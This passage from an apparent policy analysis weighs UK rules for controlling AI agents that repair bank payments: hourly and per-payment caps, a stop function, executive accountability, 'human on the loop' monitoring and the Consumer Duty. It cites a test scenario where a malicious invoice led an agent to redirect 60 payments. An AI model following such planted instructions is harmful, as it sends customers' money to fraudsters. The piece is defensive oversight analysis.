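| Stop function | Cut off the agent's access and hold repaired payments that have not left | Within a minute of the decision |

Payment volume doubles on payday, so a much lower hourly cap would stop the agent when customers are waiting for their wages. If the agent began releasing payments as fast as it could and staff took 45 minutes to stop it, the cap would still limit the total to £5 million.

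The £10,000 limit protects customers' house deposits, where one mistake could be intolerable. If 2% of held payments exceed it, repairing those 800 payments a day by hand would occupy ten of the 50 staff.

The limit on repeated payments would help most against the malicious invoice that redirected 60 payments worth £72,000 in the earlier test scenario. The attacker would receive five payments, worth £6,000, before the agent had to wait for a person. The limit would also delay payments to some honest suppliers that had changed banks.

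The limits in the table are much weaker against a bad update that makes 1% of repairs wrong, because the 400 wrong payments a day are of ordinary size and go to many different accounts. The bank could add a daily cap on changed account numbers. If the agent normally changes 1,200 a day and the update adds 400 needless changes, a cap of 1,400 would stop it after 21 hours and about 350 wrong payments, which is within the bank's limit of 500. But if the agent still makes 1,200 changes and now gets 400 of them wrong, the cap would not stop it because the total has not changed.

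Limits suit trading because an order is a narrow action with a price and a quantity, and the market supplies an independent price to check it against. The closest equivalent to that check for a UK payment is Confirmation of Payee, a service that tells the sending bank whether a name matches an account. It would catch many wrong account numbers, but not a fraudster who has opened an account in a similar name.

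Other agents do work that has no such reference. A bank can cap the number of complaints an agent rejects in a day, but no cap can block only the unfair rejections.

For agents that move money, though, caps are simple to impose and work even if nobody understands the model. The resilience rules don't require them, but guidance could easily fix this apparent omission.

### Making executives answerable

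The senior managers regime makes named people answerable for having technical controls, but contains none itself. The regulators approve a firm's most senior executives, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. To penalise an executive for a firm's failure, a regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that the executive was responsible for the part of the business where the breach occurred, and that the executive did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

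One agent can fall within several executives' responsibilities. At the payments bank, the head of operations is probably responsible for resilience, another executive for model risk (a responsibility the PRA expects banks to assign), and a third for the payments business. If the agent's error rate rises, each might assume a colleague is dealing with it. The bank should put one executive in charge of the agent, with the power to stop it.

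The obvious way for that executive to show control is to have people approve the agent's work. Checking 40,000 repairs a day at five minutes each would take 417 people working eight hours, and the bank has 50 repair staff. If those 50 approved every repair, they would have 36 seconds for each one, and a regulator could fairly doubt that they were really checking. Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables also thought agents challenge the idea of keeping a human in the loop.

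The OCC's framework includes a more workable alternative to a human "in the loop", who reviews an action before it happens. Morrison Foerster explains that a human "on the loop" instead actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. An executive who relies on monitoring would need evidence that it works. She might show that she set the agent's limits according to the harm it could do, checked its error rate every day and acted when it rose. Records of staff rehearsing how to stop the agent would be stronger evidence than a policy document.

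No firm told Mills that the accountability model should change, but many were considering how to keep complying as they automate more. He expects accountability to become harder to trace as firms depend more on model providers. That makes investigations harder, but it doesn't excuse the executive. The PRA, for example, fined TSB's former chief information officer over the bank's supervision of a supplier. An executive who blames a provider's update will have to explain how the bank planned to find out about updates.

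That fine came five years after TSB's failure. The regime can make executives careful before they deploy an agent, but it won't stop one that has gone wrong. Personal liability may also encourage the wrong kind of care, such as collecting sign-offs that will look good in an investigation. This could explain some of the caution that firms described at the roundtables.

### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty requires a firm to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and monitor the outcomes they get, including whether some groups do worse than others. It applies even if nothing is disrupted and the service isn't on the firm's list of important services. It can therefore cover the lender whose agent gradually starts rejecting sound applicants and the bank whose agent sends out 20,000 wrong interest statements.

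The Duty is less helpful for deciding how accurate an agent has to be. Once the payments bank has measured an error rate of 0.1%, it can foresee 40 wrong payments a day. The Duty rests on what is reasonable, so it doesn't demand perfection, but it gives the bank no number to aim for. A sensible bank would compare the agent with the staff who used to do the work, and look at how quickly it can find and correct the agent's mistakes. If the agent makes half as many errors as people did but the bank takes three times as long to correct each one, customers may well be worse off.

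The Duty also leaves out most large business customers, even though the same agent repairs their payments. It depends on monitoring that may come too late. At the rate of 100 a month assumed earlier, a lender that reviews outcomes every quarter could reject 300 sound applicants before it sees the pattern.

### Whether resilience should lead

The table sets the four alternatives beside the resilience rules. The speeds are rough judgements about how each works in practice.

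| Rules | What they control | What counts as failure | Speed of response | Treatment of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational resilience | The service | Disruption beyond the impact tolerance | Hours to days | The firm maps them and prepares for their failure |
| Model risk management | The model | Outputs too inaccurate for their use | Weeks to months | The firm validates its own use of a vendor's model |
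| Algorithmic trading | The algorithm and its orders | An order outside its limits, or disorderly trading | Seconds | The firm remains fully responsible for software it buys or outsources |
| Senior managers regime | The executive | The firm breaks a rule and the executive did not take reasonable steps | Often years | The executive must see that the firm supervises them |
| Consumer Duty | Outcomes for retail customers | Poor outcomes or foreseeable harm | Months, depending on monitoring | The firm still answers for work it outsources |

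Shelby makes a strong case for letting resilience lead, partly because of timing. The resilience rules already apply, so they "bite first", while EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to defer the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. He thinks firms that treat AI purely as a matter of model risk and ethics are preparing for the wrong examination.

Another argument is that resilience work can supply a limit the other rules need, because validators and engineers cannot tell from the software how many wrong payments customers can bear. The resilience rules also cover many insurers and payment companies that SS1/23 does not.

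The opposing view is that a bank should first restrict what the agent can do, then check that it does it well, and keep resilience as the backstop for when those controls fail. An impact tolerance marks the point at which harm becomes intolerable, so a bank that managed its agent only to that limit could still do a lot of damage through small daily errors that never look like a disruption. The OCC's framework is closer to this arrangement. Resilience is one of its six pillars and contains only two of its sixteen components, operational resilience and cybersecurity.

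Supporters of a backstop can also argue that resilience teams know how to rehearse an outage, but few have experience measuring whether a model's decisions are right. If these teams took the lead, they could produce excellent plans for losing the agent but weak checks on its daily work. Supporters of resilience could answer that model risk teams have the opposite weakness, since they may know an agent's error rate but not who would do its work if it became unavailable.

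If AI agents cause their largest losses through sudden breakdowns, such as a provider withdrawing a model, banks should spend most on fallbacks and rehearsals. If the losses come mainly from a steady accumulation of bad decisions, banks should spend more on validation and outcome monitoring. Nobody has enough loss data to tell which will cause more harm. The incident reports that UK firms must file from March 2027 will be of limited help, because they will mostly record breakdowns, while many small errors will fall below the reporting thresholds.
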